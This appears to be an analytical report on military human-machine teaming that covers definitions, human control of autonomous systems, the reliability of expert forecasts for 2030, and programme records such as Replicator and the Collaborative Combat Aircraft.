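# Human-machine teaming in military operations: what could be fielded by 2030 and how to assess it

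## What human-machine teaming means and which military problems it addresses

Human-machine teaming means that people and partly autonomous machines share a military task, and the output of each changes what the other does. A fighter pilot is teaming with an uncrewed jet when the pilot sends it ahead to look for air defences and changes course because of what it finds. The idea took hold in defence policy in the mid-2010s, when Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, made it part of a plan to offset Chinese and Russian military gains. *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (Nurkin and Siegel, 2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, lists at least seven countries that had a programme under way for this kind of jet by August 2023: the United States, Australia, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, Turkey and India.

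Planners now want to know which of these arrangements ordinary units could have by the end of 2030, and whether they would be worth having. An arrangement is worth having only if the human and machine together do the job better than a crewed aircraft, a missile or a larger staff would, and a programme can deliver the machine on time without meeting that test.

### Where a team begins

*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch et al., 2024) defines teaming as a complex military process with a feedback loop between human and machine that changes the behaviour of both. The paper is a joint policy guide from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American non-profit concerned with AI and national security. In its example, operators send a drone into contested airspace under rules of engagement that limit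 what it does. The drone classifies targets without anyone's direct help, and its classifications change what the operators decide next. By contrast, an artillery gunner knows what the gun can do, can predict the result apart from errors and malfunctions, and never has to respond to something the gun worked out by itself.

Kaushal and colleagues reserve a second term, human-machine collaboration, for mental work such as analysis, planning and especially decision-making. Collaboration is easiest to treat as a narrower case of teaming, since both involve the same loop. Ukraine's GIS Arta software, which takes in requests for artillery fire and distributes them among the available guns, shows how close the two are. The people who plan with the software are collaborating with a machine, even though the guns remain tools.

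The loop test doesn't clearly separate teammates from tools. A radar that locates enemy guns also produces information that changes a gunner's decisions, but nobody calls it a teammate. The drone seems different because its software chooses among interpretations or actions within limits set by a person, so the operator has to allow for its choices. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of a 2022 US National Academies study on military AI, similarly counts a machine as part of a team only if it has some autonomy and the members depend on one another. A soldier's gun, helmet and map don't meet those conditions, however heavily the soldier relies on them.

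Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) define teaming much more strictly in *What, Why and When?*, a Geneva Centre for Security Policy paper. They require two-way communication, roles that shift as the task changes, shared awareness of the situation and shared mental models, meaning that each member can anticipate what the others need and will do. They do not consider it teaming when a drone operator's image-recognition software finds a target that artillery then destroys. On their scale from tool through collaborator to teammate, Project Maven, the Pentagon's software for flagging objects in surveillance footage, sits between tool and collaborator. The "loyal wingman", an uncrewed jet that accompanies a crewed one, is closer to a teammate but does not qualify as one. They concluded in February 2024 that no real human-machine team was yet in operation, partly because AI was then poor at planning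 and solving problems. AI has improved a great deal since, but that alone does not show whether people and machines can maintain a shared understanding of a battle under fire.

Nurkin and Siegel, by contrast, count all interaction with AI agents, including software that has no physical form. Whether a forecast of "teaming by 2030" comes true can therefore depend on the definition alone. Some teaming is already in service under the RUSI definition, while there may still be none in 2030 under the Geneva definition.

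Researchers also use the word "team" for different arrangements. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 54 experiments from 53 papers by how the team worked. The largest group, 18 experiments, had one AI advising one person, who usually made the final decision, often about how to label an object. Another 11 had teams of three or more members who all depended on one another. Hughes and Habli searched for the phrase "human-AI team", so they will have missed military work that goes by other names, such as manned-unmanned teaming. Their warning still holds that a result about accepting or rejecting a label is weak evidence of how a pilot would work with two jets.

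### Teammates or tools

The best-known case against the word "team" comes from the American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the field, he argues that calling machines teammates blurs responsibility, risks both over-reliance on machines and aversion to them, and leads designers to imitate human sociability. He prefers "supertools", powerful and predictable appliances that leave the person plainly in charge. In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) object that collaboration assumes parties of similar status, and argue that respect for human dignity may require a sharp line between real peers and fake ones.

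The National Academies committee accepted part of Shneiderman's objection but kept the word "team". Armed forces have long worked with birds, dogs and other mammals, so a team need not be all human. The committee also expressly rejected the idea that the person and the machine must have the same authority or responsibility. Its more interesting argument, about design, is that more capable machines need more coordination. An engineer who thinks of the machine only as a tool may never specify how it should signal that a situation is beyond its limits, or how it should hand a task back to a person who is busy with something else.

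Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that the human's role is like that of a working dog's handler. A handler cannot know what the dog is thinking and does not need to, because long familiarity gives the handler a sense of when it may misbehave. The handler remains responsible for letting the dog off the leash. The analogy suits opaque software fairly well but is harder to apply to military practice. Much of the interest is in attritable machines, which are cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them in combat, so few operators will spend years with one airframe. Operators would instead have to become familiar with the software that every copy shares, and a single update could make that familiarity obsolete.

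Whether a force calls the machine a tool or a teammate affects what it writes into the contract, teaches its crews and tests, though not what the machine can do. If the machine is a teammate, testers have to measure the human and machine together rather than the machine alone. The strongest argument for calling it a tool concerns responsibility. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) cites research in which making people accountable for their performance or accuracy reduced automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But a force can assign responsibility clearly whichever word it uses, and "team" does no harm as long as a named person is responsible for the decision.

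### Forms of human control

A person is *in the loop* when the machine needs the person's approval before it acts. A person is *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. A person is *out of the loop* when nobody can intervene after launch. These labels fit individual functions better than whole machines. For example, one uncrewed jet may keep itself level unsupervised, choose its route while a pilot watches, and release a weapon only when the pilot consents.

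Full autonomy is therefore different from teaming, and a force can have either without the other. Kaushal and colleagues use "full autonomy" for systems that people only design and start, which removes the mutual dependence that defines a team. A team still needs some machine autonomy, because an operator who has to steer every vehicle by hand can do little else. Israel's Harpy, a munition that circles, searches for radar signals and dives on their source, is highly autonomous but not a teammate, because it sends its launch crew no information to act on.

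Even the label "autonomous weapon" is disputed, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The Pentagon defines such a weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) think it would be difficult to name a fully autonomous weapon in successful use, yet the Harpy appears to meet the Pentagon's definition.

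US doctrine is gradually moving from the first form of control to the second. In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the new guidance contrasts today's practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The guidance adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, so the passage describes an expectation, not current practice. Standing US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean real-time control.

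Having a person in the loop does not guarantee control either. A NATO working group, cited by the National Academies, said that meaningful control requires freedom to choose, the ability to affect the system, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict how the system will behave. Combat reduces all of these. Jamming, for example, cuts the link through which the person would intervene. Hepworth and colleagues therefore want to replace control with command, in which the commander sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk beforehand and the machine works within them when contact fails, much as Western armies expect of junior leaders. They concede that the comparison is incomplete, because this style of command depends on mutual trust and a machine cannot trust its commander. A plausible forecast in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal,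 is that people struggling to keep up with machine-speed systems will bundle decisions and defer to recommendations until their control is an illusion.

### The operational problems

Military staffs have more data than they can read. Satellites, drones, commercial sensors and civilians' phones all feed headquarters, and some military sensors are underused because sorting their output takes too long. Kaushal and colleagues cite low-frequency active sonar, which can detect submarines at very long range but raises so many false alarms that crews cannot rely on it alone. Machine learning could filter those alarms and make the sonar far more useful without new ships.

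The same overload is partly why decisions are slow. Planning a supply run, coordinating with a neighbouring unit and assigning aircraft each take hours of routine staff work. Software that did this work would let a smaller headquarters produce more courses of action, the alternative plans a commander chooses from. American and British thinkers hope such software could let small units cut off from headquarters plan for themselves, while China's military expects it to give senior commanders tighter control over distant formations.

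Other problems are physical. Long-range missiles and dense sensors have made some areas, particularly in the western Pacific, too dangerous for crewed aircraft and ships to enter without unacceptable losses. Uncrewed systems could go in first, as sensors, jammers or decoys, and make the defender reveal radars and use up missiles. This requires many systems, but Western forces have spent decades buying fewer, more expensive platforms. The 2019 attack on Saudi oil plants showed the value of numbers, as air defences proved completely ineffective against 25 drones and cruise missiles. For ground forces, Kaushal and colleagues set a modest target of vehicles about as expendable as a tank in the Second World War, when Britain lost some 2,700 Shermans on the Western Front. However, Nurkin and Siegel note that even attritable systems and their payloads can cost several million dollars.

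Another problem is supply. Forces that disperse to survive missile attack are harder to feed, fuel and arm, and the large depots that make logistics manageable are obvious targets. Uncrewed boats, trucks and aircraft could carry loads to scattered units without risking crews, and planning software could handle the extra routes. The vehicle may be expendable, but losing it could still leave a unit short of ammunition.

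A force could buy something simpler for several of these problems. A decoy on a fixed route also draws fire, and a cruise missile also reaches a defended area without a crew. The argument for teaming is that people are better at handling context and improvising, machines are better at volume, speed and repetition, and a combination should outperform either alone. The National Academies committee doubted that this happens by default, and judged that the team will do better only if people can understand and predict the AI, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its output, and exert control in time. Needing fewer operators will not always shrink the force, because machines need mechanics, spare parts and transport, and an enemy who cannot beat the machines has good reason to target the few people who direct them.

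### A pilot and an uncrewed jet

An invented and much simplified mission shows how the parts fit together. A pilot flies a crewed fighter and directs two uncrewed jets, broadly like those the US Air Force wants from its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme.

Before take-off, planners program the jets with the area where they may fly, the kinds of target they may look for, the fuel level at which they must turn back, and what to do if the radio link fails. In the air, the pilot's display shows each jet's position, fuel and weapons, and symbols for whatever its sensors have detected. The pilot does not see the raw sensor data or steer the jets, but gives them a broad instruction, such as to search a valley for air-defence radars and stay north of the river.

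Mission autonomy is the software that turns such an instruction into manoeuvres. It chooses the route, the height and when to switch on the sensors, using only map data, the positions of the other aircraft and the signals the jet's receivers pick up. When a radar starts transmitting, the software compares the signal with a stored library, labels the source a probable missile battery, turns the jet away and sends back the label, the location and a level of confidence.

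The label may be wrong, or the battery may be a decoy. The pilot can now send the second jet to look from another angle, take the fighter around the threat, or attack. If the pilot authorises one weapon against that target, the software works out the firing position and releases the weapon. If jamming cuts the link before the pilot authorises an attack, the jet follows the rule the planners loaded. That rule might let it go on searching or send it home, but would not let it fire.

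The pilot and the jet each changed what the other did. If the jet had only flown a fixed route with a jammer running, it would have been more like the artillery piece and much easier to build. The weak point is the pilot's attention. A pilot in the middle of a fight may accept the label without checking it, and supervising four jets instead of two leaves less time for each. A force has to measure how many machines one person can supervise effectively, which researchers call fan-out, because a manufacturer's promise is not enough.

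### What "fielded" means

A capability is fielded only when an operational unit has received it, has trained with it and has authority to use it. Press releases often describe a successful flight of that kind over a test range as a capability, but several steps remain between the flight and fielding, and a programme can stall at any of them.

| Step | What has happened | Usual technology readiness level |
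|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A developer has shown the idea working, often on a borrowed aircraft under easy conditions | 5 to 6 |
| Prototype | A machine close to the intended design has performed realistic tasks | 6 to 7 |
| Order | A government has signed for production machines | 7 to 8 |
| Delivery | The armed force has taken possession | 8 |
| Initial operational capability | Commanders have declared a first unit able to use the system in operations | 8 to 9 |
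| Use at scale | Many units have it, with spares and replacements for losses | 9 |

The right-hand column uses a scale that NASA devised in the 1970s and defence ministries later adopted. At level 1, scientists have observed a basic principle. At level 4, components work together in a laboratory. A prototype works in conditions resembling the real ones at level 6 and in an operational setting at level 7. At level 8, the finished system has passed its tests, and at level 9 it has proven itself on real missions. The levels match the steps only loosely, because governments sometimes order systems early and accept the risk.

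Years can pass between steps. The X-35, the demonstrator for the F-35 fighter, flew in 2000. The US Marine Corps declared initial operational capability in July 2015 with a single squadron, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production only in March 2024. A small uncrewed jet should move faster because it needs no cockpit or life-support systems, but it goes through the same steps. Declarations of initial operational capability need careful reading because each service sets its own criteria and can adjust them to meet a date.

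Technology readiness levels also leave out the human members of the team. A jet may be at level 7 while its pilots still practise on a mock-up of the display and nobody has settled how many jets each can handle. Human factors specialists have developed a matching nine-step scale, the human readiness levels, to record how ready a system is for its users.

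## Expert forecasts for 2030 and how far to trust them

In the winter of 2022–23, RUSI and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked a group of experts which human-machine teams American and British forces could realistically field by 2030. The resulting list of candidates is useful, but it is a weak forecast because nobody could later show that it was wrong.

### The London and Washington workshops

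The two organisations held three workshops, each meeting in both cities at once, and worked separately with the US Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory and the British Ministry of Defence. On 10 November 2022, participants identified existing capabilities and forecast which other capabilities forces could field by 2030. On 8 December, they refined the list and asked what forces would need in order to adopt these capabilities quickly. On 2 February 2023, they discussed how the Pentagon and the Ministry of Defence should carry out that adoption. Kaushal and colleagues combined the results with a literature review and further consultations in the guide they published in January 2024.

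They describe the participants only as experts and practitioners from the national security and emerging technology communities, so readers cannot tell how many took part or how many worked for companies that sell uncrewed systems. The first list also predates OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and the boom in language models that has since changed what planning software can do.

The guide prioritises five kinds of capability. One is tools for sensing, analysis and planning, which would feed live intelligence into plans and simulations and estimate the outcome of each course of action. Whether people decide better with such tools has to be tested in controlled experiments. Low-cost sensing and attack platforms would let a force strike from many directions at once. Uncrewed resupply, which armies have since tried in Ukraine, would use machines placed in the theatre beforehand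 or sent in later. Enhanced deception would mislead the enemy's commanders and software. Predictive maintenance, which the guide covers in only a few lines, would estimate when a part will fail so that mechanics can replace it first.

Participants also said adoption would depend on new operating concepts, better interfaces, a trained workforce, ethical guidelines, places to experiment, experiments by units in the field, and acquisition reform. Some of these exist in part. Crews of warships with the Aegis air-defence system already set limits for an automated system instead of controlling it directly, and could teach others. Other conditions looked far off. Flying a drone over Salisbury Plain, a British Army training area, required an elaborate permissions process, and specialist military AI companies may aim for margins of up to 25% of costs, well above what defence contracts usually pay.

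The forecast is that forces could field these systems by 2030 if they first change how they buy, train and experiment. Kaushal and colleagues put no dates on these enablers and do not separate the essential ones from the merely helpful. To win over the services, they would start with command and surveillance, where machines add to what forces already have, and leave lethal and expendable platforms to a second phase. That order leaves less time to field the low-cost attack platforms on their list by 2030.

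For most of the families, the guide sets out an "imperative", a "promise" and a "desired effect". It gives no probability, so a reader cannot tell whether the participants thought cheap attack drones were nearly certain or only slightly more likely than not. It also gives no quantities, and its description would fit both six uncrewed jets in one squadron and a thousand across an air force. Because it does not define "fielded", even a trial unit with borrowed machines might count.

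The list also mixes prediction with advice. Kaushal and colleagues chose capabilities that would help Western forces operate inside areas defended by long-range missiles, so a family's place on the list partly reflects how much the participants wanted it. They wrote a guide for policymakers and say it makes no specific claims about large programmes. The guide is misleading when cited as evidence that a capability will arrive by 2030.

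### Two longer views

*Human-Machine Teaming 2030-2040* (Adams, Shuford and colleagues, 2023), a US Army War College study, does use probabilities. General James Rainey, then head of Army Futures Command, had asked which applications of teaming would be feasible, militarily relevant and ethically acceptable through 2040. From October 2022 to April 2023, the five students who wrote the study interviewed specialists, wrote 30 individual reports and pooled their own ratings. They tied each probability word to a range, so "highly likely" means 71–85% and "likely" means 56–70%. They stated that they were not experts in the subject and had only moderate confidence in the overall estimate.

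They think it highly likely that by 2040 many important military systems will converse with their users, handle a broad range of tasks and act with a person on the loop rather than in it. They expect some of the quickest gains in supply and maintenance, which agrees with the workshops. But most of their probability ranges are for events too vague to score. For example, they think it "highly likely" that command systems will see "significant changes". One of their few checkable forecasts is that an enforceable international standard for governing AI is unlikely (31–45%) to exist by 2035.

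Some of their evidence comes from companies with products to sell. They cite an Intel executive for the prediction that 6G mobile networks will arrive around 2030, and IBM for the claim that its own brain-inspired chip has military value. The command post they envision would rely on both technologies, along with advanced holographic displays. The period they studied also starts in 2030, so a high probability for 2040 could be correct even if almost nothing reaches units by 2030.

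*Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, Michael O'Hanlon's report for the Brookings Institution (2018), covered military technology as a whole. He warned against vague speculation about futuristic possibilities and wanted defence budgets to rest on concrete analysis. In a later brief based on that work, O'Hanlon (2022) thought military technology, including AI, could change faster than it had in the previous two decades, partly because China and Russia now had the resources to compete. This supports the general direction of the workshops' list but does not help with dates.

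O'Hanlon is unusual in having checked his own predictions. His companion paper (O'Hanlon, 2018) compares his 2000 book on future warfare with what had happened since. He had correctly expected computers to improve greatly, but had not adequately foreseen how vulnerable they would make armed forces to cyberattack, which he thought might be the most consequential development of the period. Forecasters can therefore predict a technology correctly and still miss how depending on it affects a military force.

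### How earlier forecasts turned out

The most relevant check on military forecasting, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), collected 81 statements from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020. O'Hanlon's book supplied 33 of them, and the rest came from a think-tank report, a magazine article, a US Army study project and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with four to ten of them judging each one. Where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the assessors who knew the field best. The average score was 0.76.

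The 0.76 score is less encouraging for 2030 forecasts than it looks, because the test was generous. A prediction counted as entirely true if, in any technologically developed country, a system had passed its final tests, was on sale, or was in operational use, even as an experiment. One prediction was that a tank, gun or mortar would operate without a crew. Six of the eight assessors who judged it rated it entirely true, although crewed tanks remained standard in every major army. Kott and Perconti chose this scoring rule to measure technical progress separately from political decisions to buy. Their score therefore measures whether a technology existed, and is little guide to whether ordinary units had it.

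Other choices in the study helped the forecasters. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to assess and removed caveats from those they kept, so "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available". Some predictions were easy, such as the prediction that armies would widely use computers on the battlefield. The study also does not count important technologies that the forecasters failed to predict, which Kott and Perconti call a profound limitation.

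*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied a stricter test to 435 forecasts, made between 1964 and 2000, about technology, population, the economy and other subjects. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, commissioned the study from the consultancy Bryce and chose the source documents. A forecast succeeded only if the event happened and the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. For a ten-year forecast made in 1990, the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003. About 35% of all the forecasts passed, and 37% of those about technology.

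| Kind of forecast | Study | Number checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military information technology (sensing, command, cyber and electronic warfare) | Kott and Perconti | 38 | average score 0.87 |
| Military physical technology (weapons, vehicles, protection) | Kott and Perconti | 43 | average score 0.65 |
| Extrapolation of numerical trends | Mullins | 80 | 48% succeeded |
| Analysis of trends without numbers | Mullins | 37 | 41% succeeded |
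| Models | Mullins | 109 | 38% succeeded |
| Games and scenarios | Mullins | 133 | 30% succeeded |
| Expert opinion | Mullins | 61 | 16% succeeded |

The two studies' results are not directly comparable. If an invention arrived ten years earlier than forecast, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct, but Mullins could count it as wrong.

Expert opinion, the method closest to the workshops, did worst. However, all but one of those 61 forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, so the 16% success rate may reflect one unlucky or badly worded exercise. Mullins also concludes that every method beat random guessing, which would have succeeded 21% of the time. The statistics do not support this for expert opinion, because the test found only that the experts did not do significantly worse than guessing.

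An earlier study from the same group of researchers, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), was more favourable to experts. It found that they were best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when. This makes sense for military technology, since an engineer may know that a drone will work without knowing when a parliament will pay for it. The pattern did not hold in Mullins's later sample, where only about a third of the events predicted by experts occurred, compared with two-thirds of those predicted from numerical trends.

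The evidence on whether forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they look is also mixed. Kott and Perconti report that in the 2013 study, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range ones did. *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology*, a 2026 article by New Space Economy, describes a larger follow-up for the Pentagon with 1,055 verified forecasts, where short-term predictions again did better. But Mullins, using the same 30% rule, found success rates of roughly a third at ten years, at 11–20 years and beyond 20. The same rule gave 14% for one sample of long-range forecasts and about 35% for another, so the choice of documents must matter a great deal.

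Information technology has been easier to predict than other kinds in several samples. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had thought very likely before 2000. Fewer than half of the forecasts were good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communications were. Albright argues that forecasters had a trend to follow in computing, which was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were more accurate for computers and robots. On this evidence, working versions of the workshops' planning tools and maintenance software are safer predictions than working versions of their cheap aircraft and uncrewed supply vehicles. The evidence does not show whether the software will be approved for secret networks and reach trained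 staff.

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the Mullins study, concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that old forecasting exercises teach little of value. The forecasters rarely gave probabilities, often worded predictions vaguely, and had little incentive to be accurate because nobody planned to check. There is usually no simple rival method to compare their forecasts with, so a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. Muehlhauser was not convinced by the comparisons with random guessing either. He put more weight on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of political forecasting. In those studies, accuracy fell towards chance, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected, on questions that mostly looked three to five years ahead, a range that includes the end of 2030, now four years away.

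The studies therefore justify treating the workshops' list as a set of plausible technologies, but the dates need to come from other sources. Neither 0.76 nor 35% can be read as the chance that a given capability will be in service by 2030.

### Making a forecast that can fail

"Low-cost uncrewed wingmen by 2030" sounds like a forecast, but almost any outcome could satisfy it. A usable version needs a date, a number and a source that settles the answer:

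*By 31 December 2030, will the US Air Force have taken delivery of at least 100 uncrewed jets designed to fly with crewed fighters, at an average price of no more than $30 million each, and have declared at least one unit of them operational?*

The annual weapons assessment by the Government Accountability Office, which audits programmes for Congress, could settle the question in 2031. If it lacked the figures, the Air Force's next budget request would be used instead. The thresholds here are illustrative, but someone has to set them in advance, or supporters could count a dozen prototypes as success and sceptics could dismiss 90 jets in service as failure.

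All three conditions in the question must hold. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to the deliveries, an 80% chance to the price if the deliveries happen, and an 80% chance to the declaration if both of the others hold. The combined probability is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 38%, which is below even odds although each step is more likely than not. These inputs are placeholders. A serious forecaster would start with the base rate, which is how often similar programmes have met their delivery dates, and adjust from there.

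The Brier rule then scores the forecast. It takes the difference between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and squares it:

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. If the Air Force misses the target, the forecast of 0.4 scores 0.16 and a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.64. If the Air Force meets it, the forecast of 0.4 scores 0.36 and the forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

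Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the true chance of the event is *q*, a forecaster who states *f* should expect a score of (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term depends only on how uncertain the event is. The first term is zero when the forecaster states the true chance, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse. With a true chance of 0.4, stating 0.4 gives an expected score of 0.24, and stating 0.8 gives 0.40.

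One result proves little, since the enthusiast might be lucky. The workshops could have asked each participant for probabilities on perhaps 30 such questions, with several thresholds for each topic, such as 20, 100 and 300 jets. The answers would have shown how far the experts disagreed, and by 2031 anyone could have checked whose forecasts were accurate. However, these questions would cover only whether systems are delivered. Whether pilots fight better with uncrewed wingmen is a separate question, and answering it would require a published trial.

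### The problem of deception

Such a question is hardest to write for the deception family. Kaushal and colleagues include software that could partly automate attacks on the enemy's data links and surveillance systems, and uncrewed machines that could stage false movements or imitate the radio signals of a larger force. They also include direct attacks on the enemy's AI, either by "poisoning" it with false data or by changing what its sensors detect so that it makes a known kind of mistake. Software would help planners work out how the enemy's AI reaches its conclusions.

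The evidence they offer for all this is thin, and none of it shows a unit that has fielded the capability they describe. They cite an interview with one British AI specialist and an experiment in which small changes to road signs, such as stickers, made image-recognition software misread them. The experiment shows a real weakness, but a military deceiver would usually have to fool an unfamiliar system, perhaps with several types of sensor and a suspicious analyst checking the result. They also report that Russian and Ukrainian forces have tried to confuse each other's targeting by slightly shifting GPS coordinates. This is deception in a real war, but a force can do it without a human-machine team.

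AI has become much better at finding weaknesses in software since the workshops, which makes automated network attacks more plausible than they were in 2022. Deceiving a network's owner is still a different task from breaking into the network.

The record of past forecasts does not settle how far to trust forecasts for 2030. Kott and Perconti include a 1996 prediction that a cyberattack system would be able to deceive an enemy's information system about where forces were. They report an average score of 0.94 for the prediction's category, but no score for the prediction itself. They also excluded technologies too sensitive to judge from open sources, which probably removed some of the most relevant cases.

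Secrecy will make any forecast for 2030 hard to check. Armed forces have good reason to hide deception methods that work, because an enemy who learns of one can correct for it. A forecaster could ask whether a NATO government will publish a contract for uncrewed decoys by the end of 2030, or whether an official exercise report will describe decoys drawing fire away from crewed aircraft. Both questions would have clear answers, but those answers would not establish that the deception works against an enemy who is trying to see through it.

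## Programme records: orders, budgets and delivery dates

Programme records are better evidence about dates than experts' lists, because a government has committed money and someone can later count what arrived. But officials often set programme dates while asking for that money, and the dates tend to be optimistic. A forecaster should therefore start with how long American weapons programmes have actually taken.

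### The 12-year average

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviews the Pentagon's most expensive programmes every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) covers 104 of them. For the 75 that follow the standard route for major weapons, the average time from programme start to initial operational capability has risen to just over 12 years.

That average mixes results with plans. The 43 programmes that have reached initial operational capability took 132 months on average, or 11 years. Another 17 are expected to take 149 months, and the remaining 15 have no date or a classified one. The overall average omits six programmes that are still setting new dates, most of them after long delays, so it will probably rise. The 11-year figure is sounder because it is based on actual results, but it leaves out programmes that never finish. The Army ended its M10 Booker light tank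 after more than seven years of development, and the Navy cut its Constellation frigate from 20 ships to two after more than five.

GAO also describes programmes falling behind schedule without changing their final date. In its latest assessment, only two programmes officially postponed initial operational capability by more than a year, down from six in the previous one. Eight others postponed the tests, reviews or production decisions that must come first but kept the final date. Those programmes now have less time for the remaining work and will probably miss that date too.

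The Pentagon also has a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, which programmes are supposed to complete within five years. Of the 40 that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technology, which for most systems means technology readiness level 6 or lower. Some were at level 3 or 4, the stage of laboratory work. Eight of the 18 are still on the route, and seven of those still have immature technology. GAO's example of success is the F-15EX fighter, which entered at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. Its record is weak evidence for new kinds of machine, because the F-15EX updates an aircraft that first flew in 1972.

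For small drones, 12 years is probably the wrong comparison. GAO selects programmes by cost, and its group includes aircraft carriers, nuclear missiles and submarines. The usual threshold for a major programme is more than $1 billion of development or $4.5 billion of purchases. A cheap drone can reach service much faster. The Pentagon first displayed LUCAS, an American copy of Iran's Shahed attack drone, in July 2025, and Verkkouutiset's *USA näyttää perustavan uuden puolustushaaran*, a Finnish news report, says that LUCAS was first used in combat in March 2026, against Iran. LUCAS shows how quickly a force can buy an expendable airframe, but a one-way attack drone does little teaming. The Pentagon chose a company to add more capable autonomy software only after the first drones were in service.

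GAO leaves programmes on the Pentagon's separate software route out of this assessment, so the 12-year average does not cover most planning tools. Software can still be slow to deliver. The new ground control system for GPS satellites, which is largely software, had taken 13 years and cost more than $7 billion when the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it. The maturity of the technology at the start and the number of other systems it must connect to are better guides to delivery time than whether the product is hardware or software.

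The Collaborative Combat Aircraft falls between the two comparisons. The Air Force has spent almost $1.91 billion developing it since fiscal 2024, which would put it among the major programmes by cost, although GAO's July assessment has no separate entry for it. But it is much simpler than a crewed fighter. Counting from its first contracts in 2024, the first unit would be ready in 2035 if it took the historical 11 years, or in 2029 if it took the five years allowed on the rapid route.

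### Replicator's missing thousands

On 28 August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, an initiative to field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, or by the end of August 2025 at the latest. The systems were to operate in more than one domain (air, land or sea). The plan was to spend about $1 billion over two years speeding up systems that the services already had under way, and so to show the Pentagon and Congress that faster buying was possible.

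The fullest account of Replicator is *Move Fast and Scale*, a June 2026 history by Hicks, who founded the initiative, and Sherman, her former speechwriter. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, less than four months after the announcement, and units began receiving them in May 2024. When she left office in January 2025, she said Replicator was on track. But a military official who left the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit in June 2025 later said industry had delivered "hundreds" of systems by then, with thousands more on contract.

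Even if "hundreds" meant 900, deliveries would have averaged about 70 a month up to that point, and the initiative would have needed another 1,100 in under three months to reach 2,000 by the deadline. Hicks and Sherman say they do not know whether industry met the goal on time, but suggest it may have met it since. The Pentagon has kept most of the systems and quantities secret, so outsiders cannot check.

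Replicator's founders blame the budget process for its shortfall. They had designed the programme to work without extra money, but it still needed a functioning budget. Congress passed the fiscal 2024 defence budget almost six months late and passed no regular defence budget for 2025, which largely froze spending at the previous year's levels. This explains part of the shortfall. A senator who supported Replicator wrote in April 2025 that it had spent $500 million, about half the planned total, with four months left.

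Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, an opinion piece from May 2026, also blames the drones themselves. It says they had persistent technical faults, connected poorly with existing command systems, and cost too much to build quickly in large numbers. It adds that some candidates were unfinished or existed only as concepts, and that Replicator never obtained software that could direct large groups of different drones. The piece gives no figures for individual systems, so these criticisms are as hard to verify as the founders' defence. It also argues that Replicator suffered because it had no budget line of its own, so officials had to keep moving money from other accounts. Hicks and Sherman say that using the services' existing budget lines was a deliberate choice that suited Senate appropriators and helped keep the systems secret. They also say that the second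 group of systems, which Hicks approved in the summer of 2024, put much more weight on communications and control software. This suggests that the first group fell short in those areas.

Replicator missed its August 2025 target, but that may not matter for fielding by 2030, because systems that arrive a year or two late would still be in service well before then. Its record raises more doubt about how many such machines will be available than about whether they will exist.

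### The $54.6 billion request

In late 2025, the Pentagon folded Replicator into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a body under Special Operations Command. DAWG received about $226 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration asked for $54.6 billion, nearly as much as the $57.2 billion it sought for the entire Marine Corps.

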